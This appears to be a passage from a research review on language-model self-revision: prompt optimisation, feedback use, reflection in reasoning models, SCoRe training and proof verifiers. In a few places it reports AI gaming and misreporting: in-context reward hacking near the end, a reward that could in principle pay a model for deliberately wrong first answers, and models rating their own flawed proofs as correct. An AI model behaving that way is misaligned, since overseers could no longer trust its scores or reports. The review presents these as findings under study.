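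Jain and Chowdhary (2025), in *Local Prompt Optimization*, tried to keep each revision small by having GPT-4o mark a few words of a prompt and change only those. Accuracy on two sets of school mathematics problems averaged 1.5 points higher than with free rewriting. Two of the three methods they tested also needed fewer steps, while the third needed more. The edits weren't always small, though. In their example, GPT-4o marked everything in "Let's think step by step" except "Let's", and the edit produced two new sentences about reading the problem and checking each calculation.

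The gradient comparison makes predictions that researchers can test:

- Corrupting the evaluation should hurt, because the steps would then lead to the wrong place.
- Changing the criterion should change the edit.
- A model should absorb accurate feedback, so that its errors disappear until the feedback runs out.
- A revision should beat a fresh attempt, which has no direction to follow.

A careful human editor would pass all four tests without computing any derivatives, so passing them wouldn't prove that feedback is a gradient. Failing them would be more informative, because it would also count against the looser idea that the criticism guides the revision.

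### Prompts trained on wrong answers

Melcer and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to test the effect of a corrupted evaluation. The model both answered the questions and revised the prompt. The questions came from GPQA, which covers science, and two BBEH tasks: Web of Lies, a puzzle about which characters are telling the truth, and Multistep Arithmetic, which defines new mathematical operations. In each run, the model started with a plain instruction to answer the question and revised it ten times, using three training questions each time.

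In some runs, the feedback relied on a deliberately wrong answer key. For GPQA, the key listed the option after the right one. For Web of Lies, it listed a random answer, and for arithmetic, it listed the right answer plus a random whole number between −10 and 10. In other runs, the feedback used no key. The researchers then measured accuracy on new questions, scored against the correct answers.

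The researchers repeated each of these conditions 30 times. The table shows the p-values for a loss of accuracy compared with the correct key. A p-value is the probability of a loss at least as large as the one observed if changing the key made no difference. They required a p-value below 0.0125. "One-step" means the model rewrote the prompt directly from the evaluation instead of going through the three requests.

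| Task | Wrong key, three requests | Wrong key, one-step | No key, three requests | No key, one-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Multistep Arithmetic | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| Web of Lies | 0.26 | 0.68 | below 0.001 | 0.002 |

Prompts trained on wrong answers worked about as well as those trained on right ones, with no significant loss on any task. In the numerical example, by contrast, reversing the gradient nearly doubled the error. Removing the answer key clearly hurt performance on Web of Lies.

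Melcer and colleagues think most of the gain comes from general advice, such as reasoning step by step, keeping the answer within the length limit, or not giving up and answering "unknown". A wrong answer key can still prompt that advice. If Claude answers "unknown" for all three characters in a puzzle, a key with any definite answers will show that it gave up too soon, even if those answers are false. Without a key, nothing in the feedback would show that Claude gave up too soon.

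Other results fit this account. On GPQA and arithmetic, Claude improved the starting prompt significantly when asked to make it better without seeing any questions. Seeing its own answers to the training questions helped further on arithmetic and Web of Lies. But when the researchers ran 100 revisions on the same 30 questions, Claude's accuracy on those questions didn't keep rising, as it would have if the prompt were storing individual answers. Claude also didn't learn the wrong answers when given an incorrect answer key.

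One of the best prompts for Web of Lies worked because of a false statement. A critic model had marked an answer wrong and claimed that all three characters were truthful, though one character's status could not be determined. The next round of feedback generalized this into a rule that such puzzles always have definite answers, and the prompt then told Claude never to accept "unknown" prematurely. Accuracy rose because "unknown" was usually wrong. Accurate feedback tended to produce milder advice to try several approaches first, but Claude often gave up after following it only partly.

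In a second version of the experiment, the system tested several candidate prompts before choosing one, but the researchers ran this version only five times per condition. Each comparison therefore had only a 12% chance of detecting a large loss (0.8 standard deviations) from the wrong key, so these runs provide almost no evidence about whether a wrong key matters. The 30-run comparisons had a 79% chance, so they would almost certainly have revealed a large loss if it occurred on every task, but they might have missed a moderate one. The wrong keys also carried some information, since an arithmetic answer that is off by a few units still has roughly the right size.

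Whether the model is revising a prompt or a single answer matters even more. A prompt has to serve many questions, so most of what it can usefully contain is general advice. A false correction to a single answer targets something specific. When Chen and colleagues gave six models wrong programming tests, all six models' programs got worse.

The content of feedback can also matter in prompt optimisation. *STEVE* (2026) reports that one round of revision based on failed cases improved a prompt, while one round based on cases the model had handled correctly sharply lowered its accuracy. Many rounds of revision on hard cases also eventually made the prompt worse. These results fit Melcer's explanation reasonably well, because failures can reveal a bad habit regardless of the answer key, whereas asking the model to improve a successful answer encourages it to invent a problem.

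In the original Self-Refine experiments, how much specific feedback helped depended on the task. Madaan and colleagues found that replacing specific feedback with generic feedback lowered the score for reversing a review's sentiment from 43.2 to 31.2, and that the task failed with no feedback. For code optimisation, the scores were 27.5 with specific feedback, 26.0 with generic feedback and 24.8 with none, so most of the score didn't depend on the feedback.

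### Asking for different things

If revisions follow the stated criterion, a request to correct the grammar should produce a different kind of edit from a request to develop the argument. The best test of this is in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* by Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026). They used 86 student essays about self-driving cars written before ChatGPT existed, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the same drafts under five instructions: improve generally, make only necessary edits, correct grammar without changing content, complete the essay, or expand it.

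The models shifted essays most when asked to complete or expand them, by a measure of similarity in meaning. But the shifts went in much the same direction under every instruction, while the students' own revisions were smaller and went in many directions. The table shows how the frequency of two types of word changed, with the range across the three models.

| | General improvement | Only necessary edits | Students' revisions |
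|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | up 57–90% | up 40–87% | typically under 5% |
| Pronouns | down 40–60% | down 31–56% | typically under 5% |

A request for minimal edits produced nearly the same change in style as a request for a general rewrite. Sometimes the meaning changed too. One student had written that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because their advantages didn't outweigh their drawbacks. When asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready.

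The models were also given the expert's comments, which often called for more than grammar, so some of the extra changes may have been attempts to follow them. That can't explain the whole pattern, because the students had the same comments and changed far less. Emotional language also increased more when the models weren't given the comments. A more serious gap is that the study mostly counted words and measured shifts in meaning. It didn't test whether each revision met its stated goal, and a revision that adds adjectives can still improve the grammar.

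Other evidence suggests that the request has some influence. In Tan and colleagues' translation study, asking for accuracy slightly raised the accuracy scores. *Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation* (2026) compares edits made for clarity, fluency, coherence or a change of meaning, and concludes from examples that a model's edits usually reflected the writer's intention. The model did worst on the change of meaning, making only a superficial edit where a person had added the implications of a finding. Its successful edit for clarity was also modest, replacing "less than optimal" with "suboptimal".

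Few experiments both vary the criterion and measure several qualities. To test whether revisions follow the stated objective, researchers could start with the same drafts and ask for a revision that improves accuracy, fluency, brevity or coverage of a list of points. They would score every revision on all four qualities, using programs where possible and otherwise people who didn't know which request the model had received. Suppose that asking for accuracy raised accuracy by 6 points and fluency by 5, while asking for fluency raised accuracy by 1 and fluency by 7. The accuracy request would then have a specific effect of 5 points on accuracy (6 − 1), but the fluency request would have a specific effect of only 2 points on fluency (7 − 5). The other 5 points of the fluency gain would come from rewriting of any kind.

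Giving the model opposite requests would make the test stricter. If it lengthens a text both when asked to expand it and when asked to shorten it, it isn't following the criterion. The experiment would also need a neutral request to rewrite the draft, and fresh drafts written with the criterion in the first prompt, to show whether revising improves the text more than stating the criterion at the start.

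### Accurate feedback that goes unused

Models should revise best when the feedback is written with access to the correct answer. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models under these conditions, including Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. When a model answered a question incorrectly, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake. GPT-4.1 mini could see the correct answer, the full worked solution where there was one, and all the earlier attempts, but a filter removed the final answer from its comments. The tested model had up to ten attempts and stopped once it was right.

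After ten attempts with detailed feedback, Llama 4 Maverick had solved 73.3% of the AIME 2024 competition problems, compared with 46.7% when it was told only that its answers were wrong. On GPQA, detailed feedback raised its score from 85.9% to 96.5%. GPT-4 had gained little from extra detail on three of the four puzzle and planning tasks described earlier, so the benefit of detail evidently varies across models and tasks.

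Yet all the models stopped short of the accuracy they could have reached by using all the sound feedback. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four attempts. Even the best models finished 15–25% below that estimated ceiling on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA. On an artificial multiplication task that applied base-16 rules to ordinary numbers, no model exceeded 20% accuracy.

To find out why, Jiang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the problems that the two Claude models never solved. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them, depending on the task and model, to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and nearly all the rest to faulty feedback. Two people checked a sample and agreed with 96% of the labels. Some of these percentages are based on very few problems. AIME 2024 has only 30, and one model's 85.7% on GPQA could be six problems out of seven.

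This failure, which the researchers call "feedback resistance", can occur because a model disregards a correction or because it tries to follow the correction but lacks the skill. Telling a model that the third step of an unfamiliar multiplication is wrong doesn't enable it to do that step correctly. The multiple-choice questions are better evidence that models disregard corrections. With four options, a model that never repeated a rejected answer would be right by its fourth attempt, but models often returned to the same one or two options round after round.

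Models weren't more resistant to feedback when they had been more confident in their first answers, when questions concerned better-known subjects, or when problems took more steps to solve. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so the questions can't be the whole cause. Making the choice of words more random helped little. Results improved when the researchers combined this with generating 25 answers in each round and discarding any that had already proved wrong, but still fell short of the ceiling.

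A possible cause is that the prompt contained every earlier wrong answer. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied how such a record affects the next attempt, using six very small models that called software tools or repaired programs. When choosing among four possible actions, the models gave the failed one a probability of 0.06 before trying it and 0.54 after it failed. To test whether the error message or the repeated text caused this increase, Gumaan replaced the message with a neutral acknowledgement. Repeating the failed action's wording in the prompt accounted for 83% of the effect.

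Telling the models not to repeat the action didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repetition even more common, because it restored the prompt that had produced the mistake. Replacing the action's exact wording with a description of the error removed 76% of the effect. The largest of these models had 1.7 billion parameters, so it is not yet clear whether copying also explains the plateaus in models like Claude 3.7.

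### Feedback that states the change

Feedback is easier to use when it specifies the change. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted an error in each of 500 good answers in four different ways. For instance, they removed the condition from a database command for deleting inactive users, so that it would delete every user. Two models then tried to improve the answers with different amounts of help. The table shows the percentage of errors they fixed. The two middle columns come from smaller samples.

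| Model | No feedback | Told there is an error | Told what is wrong | Told how to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 59.5 | 65.9 | 80.8 |

Gemini followed almost all the explicit corrections, but Qwen missed about a fifth of them. All the answers they revised contained an error, so the experiment can't show whether the same feedback would have damaged a correct one. Gemini's result resembles one from RefineBench, where the strongest models met nearly every requirement once Lee and colleagues told them which ones they had missed.

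The feedback also changed the kinds of edits the models made. In cases that Gemini fixed only with feedback, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the revisions made without it contained a larger share of edits to tone, length and formatting. A model judge preferred the corrected answer to the uncorrected one only 54.6% of the time in these cases. An experimenter who relied on such a judge, instead of checking whether the specific error was fixed, could wrongly conclude that the feedback had been useless.

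A score can also level off because fixing one problem exposes another. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), models wrote programs for a robot and revised them after seeing the results. After two rounds, program bugs fell from 3% of failures to none and perception errors from 11% to 7%, while failures to place an object rose from 31% to 39%. The revised programs were failing later in the task. When DeepSeek V4 programmed the robot to hang up a tool, perception errors initially caused 70% of the failures. Feedback eliminated these errors, and all the remaining failures occurred because the robot's motion planner rejected the proposed movement. The model had used the feedback, even though it still couldn't finish the task in those cases.

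More detailed feedback can make an agent perform worse. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) tested warnings that interrupted agents when a critic predicted failure. Replacing a standard warning with specific comments slightly helped Qwen-3-8B but made MiniMax-M2.1 substantially worse. Such a critic sometimes interrupts an agent that was on course to succeed, and a detailed comment may then be more disruptive than a brief one.

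### Repairing the rule that was broken

A total score can rise even if revisions ignore the fault they are meant to correct. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, checked for this by recording which rule each answer broke. They asked eight models to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

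A valid new question had to have a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, be clear and fairly simple, and not copy or closely resemble an existing test question. The models had to invent questions in half of the sessions, and in the rest they had to find existing trick questions that weren't already in the test. Three model judges checked each question, and it failed if any judge found a violation. The model then explained each failure, wrote itself advice and tried again. For comparison, it also retried without advice.

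Only 59 of the 256 first attempts were valid. Revision raised the average pass rate from 23.0% to 44.1%, but 85.4% of the revisions that failed broke the same rule as before. Some repetition was inevitable because a few violations, especially copying, were so common. If each failed revision had broken a rule at random, in proportion to how often models broke it, 74.7% would have matched the original violation. The models repeated their mistakes about 11 percentage points more often than chance would predict, whereas useful criticism should have made repetition less common.

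The pass rates also make it possible to estimate how often a revision succeeded. It follows from the averages that about 27% of the failed questions became valid on the next attempt, barely more than the 23% of first attempts that were valid. The two versions of the task differed, however:

| Task | First attempts that were valid | Failed questions that revision made valid |
|---|---|---|
| Invent a question | 17% | 13% |
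| Find a question | 29% | 44% |

The models did no better after criticism than on their first try when they invented questions, but they did improve when they searched for them, perhaps because learning that a familiar riddle was off limits left them fewer options. The comparison is slightly biased against revision, because models revised only questions that had failed, and more of these came from sessions that were going badly.

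Two of the three kinds of written advice did no better than the plain retry. A full explanation of the failure did somewhat better on average, but the advantage wasn't significant in six of the eight models. Reasoning models gained no more than the others. In one case, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that double in area every day after stating that it wasn't in the test, although it is a standard test question. On the second attempt, the model chose the same riddle and gave the same justification.

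Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that most of the gains came from having another chance. These figures support that conclusion more for invented questions than for found ones. The study's main weakness is its judges, whose verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human graders (a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A judge that wrongly marks a certain kind of question as unoriginal would probably do so again after a revision, and the study would count this as the model repeating its mistake.

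### Revising or starting again

The plain retry in that study still included an instruction to replace a failed question. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) made a cleaner comparison with fresh attempts, using three small code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. It covered 290 pairs of a model and a programming problem in which all eight earlier attempts had failed. Each method then generated four more programs, and a problem counted as solved if at least one passed both the visible tests and a hidden set.

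| What the model saw | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Only the original problem | 26 |
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and generic comments | 11 |
| Its failed program and real test results | 26 |

The generic comments had the same layout and number of points as the test results but contained no facts about the program. The models solved 15 more problems with the real results than with the generic comments, so they were responding to the content of the feedback and not merely to its presence. But they had solved 18 fewer problems when shown the failed program than when starting again, and the test results only made up for that loss.

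Equal totals don't prove that the two methods are equally good. In a small additional sample, generic comments worked better than real results, reversing the earlier finding. Larger models can sometimes do better by revising than by starting again, as GPT-4 did in Blocksworld when a program identified the first error in each plan.

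## Revision inside reasoning models and training models to revise

The loops described so far begin with a request to revise, but reasoning models check their work without being asked, in the long chain of reasoning they write before answering. Developers usually produce this behaviour with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the answer key, and training makes the chains that led to correct answers more likely. Checking isn't rewarded directly, but if chains that contain "Wait, let me double-check" tend to lead to correct answers, training strengthens the habit along with everything else in those chains. Smaller models often learn to check by imitating chains that a larger model wrote.

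Reasoning models answer, criticise and revise in one continuous text, and their checks can look thorough when they are not. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model counts the ways to shelve 3 mathematics books and 5 English books if each subject stays together. The model double-checks and notes that there are two blocks of books. It then checks again, counts six starting positions for the mathematics block, calculates 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320, and adds "Yes, that's correct." The right answer is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440, because two blocks have only two possible orders.

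### What happens after the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often such checks change an answer. They collected 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models (7 to 685 billion parameters) on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every line that stated a candidate answer, and a program compared each candidate with the answer key. People checked 426 of the marked candidates and judged that the model had identified about 94% of them correctly.

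The study defines reflection as the text that follows the first candidate answer. Over 90% of reflections ended in the same answer as before, or in another right one. In most models, fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Reflection took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. (The averages in the paper's appendix imply a somewhat lower range for the tokens, 15% to 41%.)

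The 2% figure understates the effect of reflection, because a chain typically states between three and nine candidate answers, and reflections that follow a correct answer have nothing to correct. As a share of wrong first candidates, the net gain was between 7% and 19%. Qwen3-8B gained the most, with accuracy rising from 81.2% to 84.7%.

The gains behind that average varied widely between question sets. Qwen3-8B gained 0.4 points on the AIME 2024 competition problems, 7.6 on Olympiad Bench and 5.2 on Math500, the easiest set. Some of the Math500 gain may come from misidentified candidates. Of the first candidates the extractor identified there, 92.2% were right, but the model scored 94.4% when the researchers made it stop at its first candidate.

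When Qwen3-8B stopped there, it used 30% fewer tokens across the five sets but lost 3.8 points of accuracy, which means about a quarter more wrong answers. A small classifier that predicted which questions needed more reflection reduced the loss to 2.9 points and still saved 24.5% of the tokens. Most of the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. Magistral Small, for example, stated an average of 9.3 candidate answers on Math500 and 3.9 on the harder AIME 2024.

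Liu and colleagues cut the confirmations another way, by blocking the word "wait" whenever its probability fell below a threshold. They did this because, in the chains they analysed, reflections that merely affirmed earlier work tended to begin with a word to which the model had given a fairly low probability. Blocking it shortened the output of five models by 8.4% to 18.7%, and accuracy hardly changed. This result is compatible with Tsui's finding that adding "Wait" helped models without built-in reasoning to correct planted errors. Tsui's models were about to stop with an error in place, whereas the models Liu and colleagues tested were already checking a great deal of correct work.

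### Checks before the first answer

A model may try a value, find a contradiction and change its method before it has stated any answer. Kang and colleagues count these steps as ordinary reasoning, so their results don't show that checking is useless in general.

*FoE* (2026) suggests that much of the useful correction happens early. When reasoning models dealt with errors in the first solution in a chain, 67.1% of cases were true corrections, 32.4% were false corrections, and 0.5% were refusals to correct the error. In later solutions, less than 5% were true corrections, 64.2% were false corrections, and 31.1% were refusals. Part of this decline may be a sorting effect, since errors that survive the first solution are probably the hardest for the model to notice.

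*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) describes a method that can also measure checks made before the model has reached an answer. The researchers cut a small reasoning model's chain of thought at phrases such as "Wait" and made the model answer immediately, 100 times at each cut. The change in its success rate from one cut to the next indicates whether the work in between helped.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) also found that checks made after an answer worked badly. QwQ, an open reasoning model, corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right ones to wrong ones. Its checks mostly repeated the earlier reasoning. The researchers then took 62 cases in which QwQ or DeepSeek-R1 had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut the chain just after that answer, and prompted the model to look for the cause of the error, consider alternatives and change its strategy.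 This improved the results, but the test included only wrong answers, so it did not measure whether the prompt would also lead the models to change right ones.

### Why training on reflection still helps

Models trained on reflection-rich chains are more accurate, which is odd if reflection corrects so little. Kang and colleagues investigated this by varying the amount of reflection in the training data. They selected chains from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six training sets by cutting each chain at its first candidate answer for one set, its second for the next, and so on up to the sixth, and having the original model write a final answer from there. Each set contained 28 million tokens, so the set with the most reflection covered only about half as many problems as the set with the least (3,405 compared with 6,754).

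They then fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on each set. With chains from Qwen3-8B, models trained on the most reflective data were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the least reflective data. Better first candidates accounted for 3.75 points of that gain and later correction for 0.3. With chains from DeepSeek-R1, better first candidates accounted for 2.65 points and later correction for 1.15. The models also wrote thousands more tokens of reflection per problem, so they had learned to check their answers without learning to correct much.

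Kang and colleagues suggest that each extra reflection improves the model's first attempt by showing it another route to the same answer. This is plausible but untested. A simpler reason for the small gain in correction is that the training examples mainly showed a right answer followed by its confirmation.

Another experiment weakens that simpler explanation. They took about 6,000 problems for which they had both a chain that corrected a wrong answer and a chain that only confirmed a right one, and varied the share of each kind. When none of the examples contained a correction, Llama scored 26.9%, and the chance that it followed a wrong candidate with a right one was 5.0%. When all of them did, the figures were 26.6% and 5.3%. Qwen's results changed just as little.

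Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this stage of training. The 7-billion-parameter model's first answers improved by 7.7 points, and the contribution of reflection grew by 0.1 points. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. The reward depended only on the final answer, and it was evidently easier to increase by improving the first answer than by improving reflection.

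### Why imitation teaches a model to leave answers alone

Researchers had met this problem a year earlier, when they tried to train models to make a separate second attempt. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer a problem, then asked it to correct any error there might be and answer again. The request was the same whether the first answer was right or wrong.

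The obvious approach is to collect successful corrections and train the model to imitate them. The table shows the results on 500 problems from MATH. The last two columns are percentages of all 500 problems.

| Training | First answer | Second answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
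| The same, plus right answers kept right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus right answers kept right | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

A model trained only on its own successful corrections had no training examples in which the first answer was right, and it changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. Adding such examples stopped this, but also stopped most of the corrections of wrong answers. In the fifth row, the second attempt changed no answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Kumar and colleagues measured how much text changed between the two attempts and found that the models trained by imitation often made no edits. They call this "behaviour collapse". Copying the first answer is a safe way to match examples in which the second answer closely resembles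 the first.

Another weakness of imitation is that the examples contain the mistakes of the model that generated them, while the mistakes of the model being trained change during training. When trained on paired answers, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers from the original model but worse at correcting its own new answers.

Reinforcement learning on fresh attempts removes that mismatch but doesn't prevent the collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved together and the gap between them didn't grow. On the training problems, improving a poor first answer earns the same reward as giving the best possible first answer and repeating it, and the model quickly converged on repeating.

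### SCoRe's two stages

The SCoRe method discourages the model from repeating its first answer. In the first stage, the model receives a reward only if its second answer is right, and a heavy penalty if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. The penalty is a KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. Since the first answers can hardly improve, the model can raise its reward only by writing second answers that differ from them.

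In the second stage, training rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong. Leaving aside a mild penalty for drift, the total is:

reward = r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

The multiplier α is a positive number, ideally above 1. With α = 2, chosen here for illustration, the four possible outcomes earn:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward without bonus | Reward with bonus |
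|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

The bonus therefore rewards the model for correcting a wrong answer and penalizes it for changing a right answer to a wrong one. But when α is above 1, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more reward than two right answers, so in principle a model could raise its reward by getting its first answers wrong. That didn't happen on MATH, where first answers improved by 7.4 points.

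In one example, the trained model had to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The model reduced the problem to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 and wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt it replaced the 8 with 1, which has the same remainder, and got 24, which leaves the correct remainder of 3.

The paper's headline gain on MATH is 15.6 points, because the original model lost 11.2 points on its second attempt and the trained model gained 4.4. Most of that gain comes from spoiling fewer correct answers. The introduction rate fell from 30% to 2.3%, while the correction rate rose from 9.7% to 14.5%. The trained model's final answers scored 11.8 points higher than the original model's single answers, with 7.4 points from better first answers and 4.4 from revision. Ordinary reinforcement learning for a single answer reached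 61.8%, 2.6 points below the two-attempt method.

Revision contributed much more in programming. After training on one set of Python problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro went from 52.4% to 64.6% between its first and second attempts at HumanEval, a different set. Before training, it went from 53.7% to 56.7%, so none of the improvement from training came from better first attempts.

Both stages of training contributed to the gain from revision on MATH, which fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus. SCoRe also compared well with voting, whereas prompted methods had failed that comparison in Mirzaei's tests. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, voting over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while revising 16 answers once each and then voting raised it by 10.5. Kumar and colleagues trained for only one round of revision, so they don't know whether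 further rounds would help.

### Training a verifier for proofs

SCoRe needs an answer key during training, but a proof has no short answer to look up, and bad reasoning can still reach a right conclusion. *DeepSeekMath-V2* describes how to train a verifier for proofs, starting with examples that mathematicians had marked 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor gaps and 0 for fatal errors. The verifier writes an analysis of each proof and scores it. Its reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's.

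Under this reward, a verifier that correctly scores a proof 0 earns the full reward even if the faults it describes don't exist. The developers therefore trained a "meta-verifier" on expert ratings of the verifier's analyses. It judges whether the reported faults are real and justify the score, and the developers multiplied the verifier's reward by its rating. The average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores, although the meta-verifier also supplied these quality ratings.

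The developers then used the verifier to train the model that writes the proofs. Without special training, this model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws in them. So they made it add an assessment of each proof and rewarded both parts:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model accurately reports its faults and 0 if the model rates it perfect. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

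When the finished model checks its own proof, the check is intrinsic in the sense that the prompt contains no outside information. But the model was trained earlier on outside information, in the form of thousands of expert judgements. Experiments that only ask a model to review its work include no such training. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) conclude that self-improvement is generally stronger when the available verifier is stronger, and that nearly all new refinement systems use some external signal.

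For the hardest contests, DeepSeekMath-V2 ran a search that began with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof. In each round, it revised the 64 highest-scoring proofs, using eight analyses for each. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

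These results show that the whole system works, but each round combined generating more proofs, choosing among them and revising them, so the results don't separate the effects of these steps. The rise in scores over up to eight successive attempts, mentioned earlier, comes closer to doing so. In that test, the model revised each of 32 proofs per problem independently. Selection can't explain the rise in the average score, because the average includes every run. The proof the model itself scored highest was much better than the average, which shows the benefit of selection. However, the verifier used to train the model also graded these proofs, so some of the rise could reflect the verifier's biases.

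### What each round adds

*DeepSeekMath-V2* doesn't give scores for each round of its large search, but the papers on two later systems built on its design do. In one of them, *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the search with a much smaller model, which activates 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. On 30 advanced olympiad-style proof problems, the score rose from 40.7 in the first round to 53.4 in the fifth. The first-round score already includes selection from up to 128 proofs, so that selection can't account for the 12.7-point gain. But each later round added as many as 128 revised proofs, and nobody tested whether the same number of fresh proofs would have done as well.

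*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* describes an NVIDIA system that combines three versions of one model: the general release, one trained on example proofs and one trained by reinforcement learning. They write 384 proofs of each problem in the first round and up to 192 revisions in each later round. A panel of two of the versions judges each proof 16 times and accepts it only if all 16 judgements are favourable. The table shows the scores on 30 test problems, worth 210 points in total, as marked by three outside models.

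| Stage | Problems with an accepted proof | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 13 | 91 |
| Round 2 | 23 | 160 |
| Round 3 | 24 | 167 |
| Round 8 | 25 | 167 |
| Round 8, including the best unaccepted proofs | 25 | 188 |

The jump from 91 to 160 overstates how much a single round of revision improved the proofs, because the first four rows count a problem without an accepted proof as zero. In a separate analysis, the researchers took the 384 proofs from the first round and scored the top-ranked proof of every problem, accepted or not, which gave 158 points. The later rounds therefore added about 30 points, from 158 to 188. This figure is approximate because the two rankings used slightly different judges.

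In the same analysis, generating more first-round proofs helped little. The best of 128 proofs from the version trained by reinforcement learning earned 135 points, and doubling the number of proofs raised this to 139. When the researchers instead used those extra tokens for 64 proofs from the version trained on examples, the score was 159. This version could make progress on problems that the first one couldn't. These figures make it unlikely that resampling alone would have matched the later rounds, but they don't rule it out, since seven rounds of revision can generate far more proofs than a single doubling.

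Revision affected fewer problems in the real olympiad of July 2026. The system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff, with full marks on four problems. Three of those proofs came from the first round and one from the second. The second-round proof earned seven points, so without revision the system might well have missed gold, though a first-round proof could have earned partial credit.

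The panel's strictness helps such a loop work. On 300 difficult proofs, the panel accepted about 1% of the incorrect ones and rejected 81% of the correct ones. A wrongly rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system can revise it or submit it at the end, but a wrongly accepted one ends the search. The trained verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) is also strict, accepting a proof only if all eight of its checks agree. It judged proofs more accurately than GPT-5.5 did.

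Requiring judges to agree doesn't prevent mistakes that they all make. In NVIDIA's tests, one accepted proof rested on an invalid symmetry argument, yet all three versions of the model gave it perfect scores. At the olympiad, the system's verifiers and the outside models both estimated a total of about 32 points. They overrated the proofs of two problems, which the official graders gave only one point each.

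An earlier experiment with the system provides evidence that revision can rescue weak drafts. The researchers traced each proof accepted in a later round back to its first-round draft. In 44% of cases, a quick screening with three judgements per draft would have discarded that draft. Human experts checked 14 of the final proofs in these cases and found 13 fully correct. The model may sometimes have written a largely new proof with the draft in view, but a system that only selected among its best first drafts would not have benefited from these weaker ones.

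### Separating the verdict from the feedback

The study that separates these effects most carefully uses problems with short answers. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) observed that a model finds errors more easily when it can compare a solution with a correct one. They gave Qwen3-8B the reference solution and had it write feedback. They then trained a second copy to produce the same feedback without seeing the reference, either during training or at test time.

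The test problems were ones Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than 20% of its attempts. In a loop of up to 20 rounds with an untrained verifier, accuracy soon levelled off at 20.6% while the verifier's scores kept rising. This is the pattern of in-context reward hacking. With the trained verifier, accuracy reached 27.4%. On a second set of problems, none of which the model had solved in 32 attempts, the trained verifier raised accuracy to 5.5%.

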